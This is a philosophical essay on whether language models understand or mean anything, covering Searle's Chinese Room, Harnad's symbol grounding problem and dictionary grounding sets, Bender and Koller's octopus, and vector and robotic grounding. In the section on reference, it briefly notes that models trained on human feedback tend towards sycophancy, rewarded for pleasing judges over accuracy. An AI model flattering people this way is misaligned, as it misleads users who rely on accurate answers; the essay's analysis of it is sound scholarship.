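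Searle's first reason doesn't apply to salivation by itself. As Skinner argued, one can predict that a dog will salivate at a metronome without supposing that it thinks about anything. The reason applies better to other behavior, such as looking for food where it usually arrives. His second reason is about the dog's biology, so it applies whatever the dog is doing. Searle could therefore say that the dog has beliefs and desires about food but still deny that it understands the metronome as a symbol for food.

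So a creature with a mind, such as the dog, might respond to a particular cue without understanding it. This is a reason not to infer that something grasps a meaning just because it responds reliably. But it is no reason to doubt that a program could understand, since the dog's limitation may just be that it does so little with the sound.

The room's replies answer questions, draw conclusions and correct mistakes, so it does very well on the tests that Brandom's parrot fails. If the room lacks understanding, then even perfect use of language isn't enough for understanding. But this conclusion depends on accepting that nothing in the room understands, which Searle's critics deny. The room is also a thought experiment, whereas the experiments on conditioning are evidence about real animals.

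The two cases also differ in that the dog has learned that the metronome comes before food, which it has tasted, while the man has learned that one squiggle comes before another.

### Missing meaning or missing experience

Searle's argument could be about meaning or about experience. The man in the room can't say what the character for "hamburger" refers to, and reading it gives him no feeling of understanding.

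In 1980 Searle wrote mainly about understanding and intentionality. By 2010 he was saying the argument showed that running a program isn't enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The encyclopedia notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this shift. Chalmers thinks consciousness was the issue all along, and Searle did come to hold that a state can be about something only if it is at least potentially conscious. (It need only be potentially conscious because people still understand English while they are asleep.) The philosopher Terry Horgan agrees with Searle, and thinks the room shows that genuine intentionality requires experience.

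The intuition about the original room seems to be better explained by missing meaning than by missing experience. We can establish that the man doesn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger" by asking him in English, without considering what he feels. For the water pipes and the gym, the intuition seems to be mostly about experience. People find it hard to believe that pipes experience anything and conclude that they don't understand either, which follows only if understanding requires experience.

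Several philosophers deny that understanding requires being aware that one understands. Dennett accused Searle of confusing the claim that syntax can't produce semantics with the claim that it can't produce *consciousness* of semantics. On Dretske's theory, a belief is about something because of its history, whether or not the believer is aware of having it. Larry Hauser argued that Searle moved too quickly from "it seems to me that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing", since the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it. This is hard to believe of someone who can't use the Chinese word for "hamburger" to order one, but it is more plausible of a system that can.

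An example in the encyclopedia supports those who would separate understanding from the experience of understanding. Suppose someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answer "12", but your experience is of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If you understood the question about 5 and 7, then understanding depends more on what you can do with a question than on how it feels. But the example is so strange that it is hard to be confident about which question you understood.

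According to the *other minds reply*, people judge from behaviour that others understand Chinese, so they should judge a computer in the same way. Searle answered that he was asking what people attribute to others when they say that others understand, not how they know it. He thought understanding was more than computation and output, because these can occur without it.

Searle's reply is correct as far as it goes, but it relies on the Chinese Room having already shown that computation and its output can occur without understanding. It also gives no guidance to someone who has to decide whether an unfamiliar being understands. If aliens with a completely different biology landed and began to converse in Chinese, most people would think they understood it without waiting for a study of their brain chemistry. If experience makes no difference to behaviour, evolution couldn't have favoured it,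 since creatures with and without it would have done equally well. Searle can answer that experience does help to cause behaviour in people, even if a computer could produce the same behaviour in another way.

### Language models

Language models now hold long conversations in Chinese, which greatly weakens a long-standing objection to the Chinese Room. In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper complained that a program good enough to pass as a Chinese speaker was so far beyond existing technology that nobody could learn anything from imagining it. The models also help Searle's opponents, who can now examine how such a program works.

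People disagree about what the models' success shows. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2024 that they had "learned to understand human language". The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder took a middle position in 2023, comparing a chatbot's understanding of its words to people's understanding of quantum mechanics. Physicists can use the equations to make excellent predictions without knowing why they are as they are. Schank had become more sceptical by 2015, when he said that no computer could understand what someone told it.

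The encyclopedia reports a conversation from 2024 in which ChatGPT first said that it understood English, and then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it had no true understanding. Neither statement is good evidence of whether ChatGPT understands English, because its training data contained much writing about the Chinese Room, and developers also train their models in how to describe themselves.

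Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a conclusion like Searle's from claims about communication. Their argument has two premises:

1. A speaker's words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have intentions of the right kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Suppose a woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would say that her statement is false, even though her listeners could easily interpret it as true. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here. They make similar points about two other examples. In "Sita saw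 Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a boy who is 130 centimetres tall only if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds.

These examples would show only that a model's *ambiguous* sentences lack a definite meaning, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a more general argument. Words are sounds or marks that could have meant anything. Conventions give them their usual meanings, but many conventions are possible, and something has to determine which apply. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. They argue that the speaker's intention determines which language she is using, within limits. She can't mean the back of a car if she is in Toronto and has no reason to expect her listeners to understand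 her that way.

Some philosophers think that a model could borrow its meanings from the people whose words it learned, as someone today can refer to Aristotle without having met him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing works only in special cases. For example, Sita might overhear that a bat is stuck in the window and repeat it without knowing which kind of bat was meant. What she reports then depends on what that speaker intended. A model that writes a new sentence about a bat isn't repeating anyone in particular, so it has no particular speaker's intention to rely on.

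Their first premise is less secure than the bat example makes it look. Sita's intention conflicts with the natural interpretation of her words, and the example suggests that intention determines the meaning when the two conflict. It doesn't show what determines the meaning when there is no intention. Perhaps context and convention are then enough. If a model has been writing about caves for three paragraphs and adds that a bat flew past, it seems odd to insist that nothing determines which kind of bat the sentence is about.

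Whether the second premise is true depends partly on what happens inside the models. Something in a model may well distinguish the two kinds of bat, and experimenters could change it to see whether the next sentence is about the animal or about cricket. A state that guided the model's choice of words in this way would serve some of the same functions as Sita's intention. It would still not amount to an intention to communicate in Grice's sense, which involves wanting a reader to recognise what one is trying to do.

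Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model's output only seems to have meaning, though they accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from it. Searle's argument doesn't require the output to be meaningless. He distinguished the original intentionality of thoughts from the derived intentionality of sentences, which depends on someone interpreting them. On his view, the characters that leave the room can be meaningful to the people who read them, even though the man who wrote them doesn't know what they mean.

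## The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) agreed with Searle that a computer's symbols, like the words in a book, mean something only to the people who interpret them. He asked how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own.

Suppose you have to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition you look up consists of more Chinese characters, which you then have to look up too. Harnad called this a merry-go-round. If you already know a language, the task is very difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since people have deciphered ancient scripts using their own language and their knowledge of the world. If Chinese is to be your *first* language, Harnad thought the task impossible. He added in a note that access to everything ever written in Chinese would not help.

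Searle's man in the room knows English, so he is in an easier position than a computer that has only symbols.

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle asked whether a system understands, whereas Harnad asked whether its symbols mean anything, which might be possible without understanding. Harnad also thought the problem had a solution. *Grounding* is whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they are about without help from an outside interpreter.

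Fodor and others had replied that the symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this left nearly all of the problem unsolved. A camera (as in the robot reply to Searle) supplies patterns of light, but the system still has to distinguish horses from mules and donkeys.

### From horse detectors to "zebra"

Harnad's solution builds symbols up from the senses:

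1. *Sensory copies.* A horse casts a pattern on the eye, and the system forms an internal copy that preserves the pattern's shape. By comparing two copies, it can judge whether two sights are the same and how much they differ. It can do this without knowing what either of them is.
2. *Category detectors.* Copies are not enough for recognising horses, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. A horse seen from behind may look more like a donkey seen from behind than like a horse seen from the side. So the system learns, from examples and corrections, which features distinguish horses from the things it might confuse with them. Harnad suggested a neural network for this job.
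3. *Names.* The system attaches an arbitrary name, "horse", to whatever the detector picks out. It learns "stripes" in the same way.
4. *New symbols.* The system can now combine names, as in "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could use this description to recognise one at first sight.

Harnad says that "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". In his scheme the word acquires a way of picking out the animal, whereas in Osgood's theory it acquired only faint reactions from the older words. Harnad's scheme can therefore also distinguish a spider from a scorpion.

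The zebra definition is crude. A horse in a striped blanket satisfies it, because Harnad's "&" doesn't specify that the stripes must be on the animal's coat. A fuller description would need more words, and the system would need to ground those too.

Harnad didn't think the system had a symbol by the third step. At that point "horse" is only a response that the system reliably makes to horses, and he called a set of such names "an inert taxonomy". The response isn't equivalent to the sentence "this is a horse", because someone who can say that sentence can also use its parts in others, such as "this is not a horse" or "a horse is an animal". A system that can produce only the single word has no "this" or "is". For Harnad, something is a symbol only as part of a system in which symbols combine by rules and an interpretation of the parts also makes sense of the combinations.

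By this standard a concept region is not yet a symbol, however selective it is. The brain cell that responded to Halle Berry's face and written name resembles Harnad's detector with a name attached. The regions for DOG, MAN and BITE could be equally active for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", so a system that understands these sentences must also represent who bit whom. Swapping "France" for "China" inside a language model changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent, which is some evidence that a network's features combine with one another.

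That result would have surprised Harnad in 1990. He accepted Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that neural networks don't combine their parts the way symbols require, so he used the network only to detect categories and left the combining to a symbolic system.

### A six-word dictionary

Harnad's scheme doesn't require people to learn every word through their senses. It requires them to learn enough words that way to define the others, and for a small dictionary one can work out which words those are. The table lists the main words in each definition and ignores the rest:

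| Word | Words in its definition |
|---|---|
| zebra | horse, stripe |
| horse | animal, foal |
| foal | horse |
| animal | horse |
| stripe | line |
| line | stripe |

Someone who knows none of these words can't learn any of them from the dictionary. The definition of "horse" uses "foal", whose definition uses "horse", and "stripe" and "line" are defined only in terms of each other. Learning "zebra" outside the dictionary doesn't help with the other words, because no definition uses it.

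Now suppose that the person learns "horse" and "stripe" by seeing examples. They can then work out "foal" and "animal" from "horse", "line" from "stripe", and "zebra" from the two together. Two is the smallest number of starting words that lets them learn all six, because there are two groups of circular definitions and they need a starting word in each. "Horse" and "line" would also work, so there is more than one smallest set. If the person did not start with "horse", they would need three words: "animal", "foal" and either "stripe" or "line".

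Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, did the same for real dictionaries in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014). They call a set of words a *grounding set* if someone who knows those words can learn all the others by looking them up in the right order. A set is a grounding set exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions. Someone who knows no word in a circle can't learn any of its words by lookup, because each definition uses another word in the circle. But if they know a word from every circle, then as long as any words remain unknown, they can already read the definition of at least one.

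They first removed every word that no definition uses, such as "zebra" in the table, and repeated this until they could remove no more. About a tenth of the words remained, which they call the *kernel*. Within the kernel they looked for the smallest grounding sets:

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
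| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In each dictionary, the smallest set contains about 1.3 to 1.5 per cent of the words. For the two larger dictionaries the true minimum may be slightly lower, because several days of calculation gave only a nearly optimal answer. Each dictionary has a vast number of smallest sets.

These numbers depend on drastic simplifications. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word, ignored words such as "if" and "off", and treated each definition as an unordered collection of words. A person who knew only 373 words would have great trouble with a real dictionary. The group says such a set would be enough in principle, but not necessarily in practice.

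Words in the kernel tend to be common ones that people learn young, which fits the idea that people learn them mostly from experience and use them to learn the rest. Concreteness fits this idea less well, because more than half the words in each of the smallest sets came from the central part of the kernel, where words are on average no more concrete than in the dictionary as a whole. An algorithm chooses the words in these sets because they break circles of definitions, and some may be hard to teach by pointing. The analysis shows only that a learner must learn some words from a source other than the dictionary. Harnad further claims that the senses must supply them.

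### Everything ever written

A language model trained only on text is very nearly in the situation that Harnad called impossible. Its training data contains far more than a dictionary, but it has learned every word from text. If the analysis of dictionaries applies to it, none of its words are grounded in anything outside text, and training it on more text can't change that.

Yet such models learned to use Chinese and English very well. In 1990 Harnad expected that absurd mistakes would reveal when a system was ungrounded. A program might answer questions about a scene sensibly, then give the wrong answer when asked whether a phone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Language models now seldom make such mistakes, so their mistakes are a less convenient sign that something is missing.

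Harnad has kept his view of meaning and looked for another explanation of how well language models perform. In *Language writ large* (2025), a dialogue with ChatGPT, he holds that the models "completely lack sensorimotor grounding", and that some of their apparent depth may come from constraints in human language that show up only at a very large scale. One constraint he lists is that definitions depend, in the end, on words that people learned through their senses, so what people write already reflects what they have seen and done. Another is *iconicity*, or resemblance. The word "horse" looks nothing like a horse, and in an earlier version of the article (Harnad, 2024) he says that if words did resemble things, there would be no grounding problem. But he thinks that propositions may resemble the world in some way when there are enough of them. If so, text contains more of the world than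 the dictionary example suggests, and the question is whether a model can get meaning from text or only learn to write good sentences.

### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can learn sentences but not what they mean. In their example, two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

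At first A doesn't notice. A sends instructions for building a catapult that throws coconuts. B has responded to similar messages with praise, so the octopus replies that this is a great idea, though it couldn't build the catapult or pick out a coconut. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what to say.

According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026), Bender and Koller define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks or sounds, and *meaning* as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. A system that receives only form has no examples of this relation to learn from.

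The bear example is the weaker of the two. Bender and Koller tried a similar request on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless answers. A current model would give sensible advice, because people have written a good deal about bears. The octopus fails partly because it has read so little. The catapult example is harder for a defender of language models to answer. The octopus succeeds there, but apparently only because A reads a meaning into its reply. If good answers don't count in the octopus's favour, though, its bad answer about the bear can't be the main evidence against it. The argument has to rest on the claim that form alone is compatible with too many meanings.

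### Swapped interpretations

A small example shows why someone might think so. Suppose that a reader has these three sentences and nothing else:

- Mip is next to Tal.
- Tal is next to Zor.
- Mip is not next to Zor.

All three are true on each of the following interpretations:

| | Houses | The same houses, swapped | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mip | left-hand house | right-hand house | Monday |
| Tal | middle house | middle house | Tuesday |
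| Zor | right-hand house | left-hand house | Wednesday |

The reader can work out that Tal is in the middle, but not whether Tal is a house or a day, or which end Mip is at.

More text can rule out the swapped interpretation only if the reader already knows what some of the words mean. Suppose that the left-hand house is the taller of the two end houses, and the reader learns that Mip is taller than Zor. This rules out the swapped interpretation if "taller" means taller. But a reader who has nothing but text could take "taller" to mean *shorter*, which makes the new sentence true under the swapped interpretation as well. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that, for any interpretation of a language, one can exchange the things that the names stand for and adjust the meanings of all the other words so that every true sentence stays true.

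So relations among words can't by themselves determine a single interpretation, whether the text has three sentences or a trillion words. The same is true of relations among a person's thoughts, so many philosophers conclude that something else, such as a causal link to the things themselves, must help determine what thoughts are about.

Still, the interpretations that fit a large amount of text may be very contrived. The real world mostly lacks the symmetry of three houses in a row, and the philosopher Anders Søgaard relies on this lack of symmetry. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his suggestion that the words for things we connect closely in our minds also end up close together in a language model's activations. The arrangement of words in the model might then have the same shape as people's representations of the world. If it does, one could lay a map of words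 over a map of pictures to see which word goes with which picture.

Eichholtz (2023), in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, mentions experimental evidence that the two kinds of map can match, but rejects the proposal as an account of reference. One difficulty is that the second map consists of a vision network's activations, not dogs and horses, so what those activations are about still has to be explained. Another is that a researcher lays one map over the other, which a language model without access to the pictures doesn't do.

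The philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus has a different objection, which would apply even if word statistics fitted only one world. She grants that the statistics of which words occur together reflect what the words mean, which some people cite as evidence that language models grasp meanings. But she points out that these statistics could explain a model's behaviour by themselves. "Ice" often occurs near "slippery" because ice is slippery, and a model can write "slippery" after "ice" from this word pattern alone.

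This is a good reason not to infer understanding from sensible output. But "statistics" describes what the model learned from, not whatever it built to predict the text. The small model trained on Othello moves also learned from statistics, and it developed a record of the board that it used to choose its moves. Attributing its success to statistics alone leaves out that record.

### Meaning without reference

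In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill question the assumption that words get their meaning mainly from a link to things. Many meaningful words, such as "unicorn", have no thing to link to. Piantadosi and Hill hold that much of a word's meaning is its *conceptual role*, which is how the concept relates to others in the same mind. A postage stamp, for example, can have almost any picture on it, and someone who knew only what stamps looked like would understand very little about them. Understanding the word mostly means knowing how stamps relate to letters, payment and the post office.

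If meaning is conceptual role, then to find out whether a model has it, one has to examine how the model's internal states relate to one another. The fact that the model learned from text, or was trained to predict the next word, doesn't show that it lacks meaning. Piantadosi and Hill think that the relations in language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, though not everything that people know.

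Their view is close to Brandom's, except that Brandom includes seeing and acting in a word's role. The swapped interpretations are less of a problem for their view than they might seem, because they can accept that relations don't determine what "Mip" refers to but deny that reference is the whole of its meaning. The reader of the three sentences does understand something about Mip. People who have been blind from birth also learn a lot about colours from what others say, including which colours are similar, and it would be absurd to say that "red" means nothing to them.

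But much of what people do with words depends on reference. Someone who shouts that there is a bear behind you is trying to tell you about the bear, and a listener who knew only how BEAR relates to FUR and HONEY would not understand the warning. Conceptual role is a convincing account of what "postage stamp" and "prime number" mean, but at best a partial account of what "bear" means.

### The vector grounding problem

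Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, accept that reference matters and argue that some language models may have it. Harnad's problem concerned symbols whose shapes are arbitrary. A language model computes with vectors, the lists of numbers that make up its activations, and these aren't arbitrary in the same way, because training gives words with similar uses similar vectors. But similarity of use is still a relation between words, which leaves open whether the vectors are about anything besides words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the *vector grounding problem*.

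They think that people often argue past each other about it because "grounding" has at least five senses. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, and Rhee both summarise the list, which looks like this for the word "dog":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Representations in the senses and the motor system, such as the look of a dog |
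| Relational | Other words, such as "puppy" and "bark" |
| Communicative | A shared understanding between speakers, for example about which dog they mean |
| Epistemic | A store of knowledge about dogs |

The dispute over activity in the brain's leg area in response to the word "kick" is about sensorimotor grounding. Harnad's dictionary has only relational grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers the original question, because each of the other kinds either connects one representation to another or assumes that something already has a meaning.

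For referential grounding they set two conditions, which they take from function-based theories of content such as Dretske's and Millikan's:

1. A state of the system carries information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training preserved the state *because* it carried that information.

A language model can meet the first condition fairly easily. What people write about spiders depends partly on what spiders are like, so a model state that depends on this writing also depends indirectly on spiders. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, through many intermediate steps.

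For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the training that follows text prediction. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people judge a model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If the judges prefer accurate answers, an answer's success depends on facts about the world. Suppose the "spider" state in a model helps it answer that spiders have eight legs, and training strengthens the state for this reason. On their account, the state is then about spiders and not just the word "spider", and it misrepresents if it becomes active for a question about ants. They argue more tentatively that text prediction alone may be enough in a few cases, such as board games, where a model can predict the next move better by tracking the pieces.

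The weak point in this argument is the phrase "accurate answers", because the judges reward answers they believe are accurate. A state that tracked people's beliefs about spiders would do as well as one that tracked spiders, and better wherever those beliefs are wrong. Models' tendency towards sycophancy suggests that this kind of training does sometimes select for pleasing the judges. The argument is stronger where success doesn't depend on opinion, as when a model writes a computer program that either runs or crashes.

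Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system could have states that refer to things without understanding language, having a mind or being conscious. In their 2026 summary of the argument, they add that a model's states might be about things for which people have no concept, because its training is so unlike human learning. If so, the label "spider" would only approximate what the model's state is about.

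### Borrowed meaning

A model's words might also get their meanings from the people it learned them from, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this idea. Rhee describes a defence of it by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who argue that a language model's inputs are more than shapes because each word has a history of people using it to refer to something. On this view, the octopus could refer to coconuts.

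Rhee accepts the history but thinks it explains too little. It connects the word "Paris" to cities in both France and Texas, yet a model usually writes about the right one. Rhee therefore proposes that reference depends on a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and habits of correction that together identify one thing. People form these profiles partly through their senses and their memories of events. A language model has neither, but human profiles leave traces in text, which training turns into stable numerical relations. When "Texas" appears earlier in a sentence, it activates one profile for "Paris" and suppresses the other.

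Features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge are indirect evidence for this, and Rhee calls any resulting reference derivative. The proposal plausibly explains how a model selects between two cities. It doesn't by itself answer the argument about swapped interpretations, because a profile made from text consists of relations, and the same relations fit more than one world. Answering that argument also requires the history of the words.

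Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, conclude from a similar starting point that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it. The models use words that people have already connected to the world.

Their paper compares two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults reliable material and interprets it. On the other route, the person types a prompt, the model produces text, and the person interprets that. If h is the person's situation, the model's answer is sound when

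P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally careful person could draw from the reliable material, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims in the model's output. The symbol ⊆ means that every claim in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. Suppose the material supports the claims that zebras have stripes, eat grass and live in Africa. An answer that mentions only the stripes and the grass is sound, but adding that a certain zebra lived to 52 would make it unsound. Floridi and colleagues call such an unsupported claim a *hallucination*, even if it happens to be true. A false claim that appears in the material is not a hallucination.

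The standard is stricter when a prompt is ambiguous. If two people with different questions would type the same words, the model can be sure of giving a sound answer only if it keeps to claims that would soundly answer both questions.

This is a useful definition of hallucination, but the mathematics does not establish the conclusion about grounding. The difference between people and models is built into the framework, which has an arrow for human experience of the world but none for the model. Floridi and colleagues also deliberately ignore the model's inner workings, where Coelho Mollo and Millière look for states with the right history. Both groups agree that a text-only model is connected to the world through what people have written. They disagree about whether that connection gives the model grounding or lets it do without grounding. The second answer seems rather strict, because it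 would suggest that a person who learned about quarks entirely from books also lacks grounding for the word "quark".

### Pictures and robots

Many current models learn from images as well as text, which seems to give them what the octopus lacked. In Harnad's scheme, this should help a great deal. A network that has learned to identify photographs of horses has something like his category detector, and if it can also combine "horse" with "stripes", it has the later steps too.

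Coelho Mollo and Millière think that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, and it could learn which patterns in the grid go with which captions without representing anything beyond the patterns. The network CLIP had learned from pictures, but it still mistook an apple for an iPod when the apple had a paper label that read "iPod". Adding a robot's body doesn't necessarily help. If a language model only translates spoken requests into commands, and a separate system moves the arms, the robot's movements haven't shaped the language model's states.

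They see more promise in *vision-language-action* models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. Developers train these models jointly on images, language, the position of the robot's body and records of its movements. Some internal states then survive training because they help the robot to act successfully. If a state for CUP makes the gripper close in the right place, its success depends on where the cup is, not on anyone's opinion about cups. This partly answers the worry about human judges, though much of the training consists of imitating recorded movements, where success means matching the recording.

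Turing's original test involves only conversation. Harnad proposed a more demanding behavioural test, the *Total Turing Test*, in which a system would also have to discriminate, identify and act on the things its words refer to, about as well as people do. One small part of the test could be to describe a zebra as "a horse with stripes" to a robot that had never encountered one, in pictures or in text, and see whether it went to the right animal. Even complete success would not have convinced Harnad that the system meant anything in the subjective sense, but he thought no test could come closer to showing that it did.
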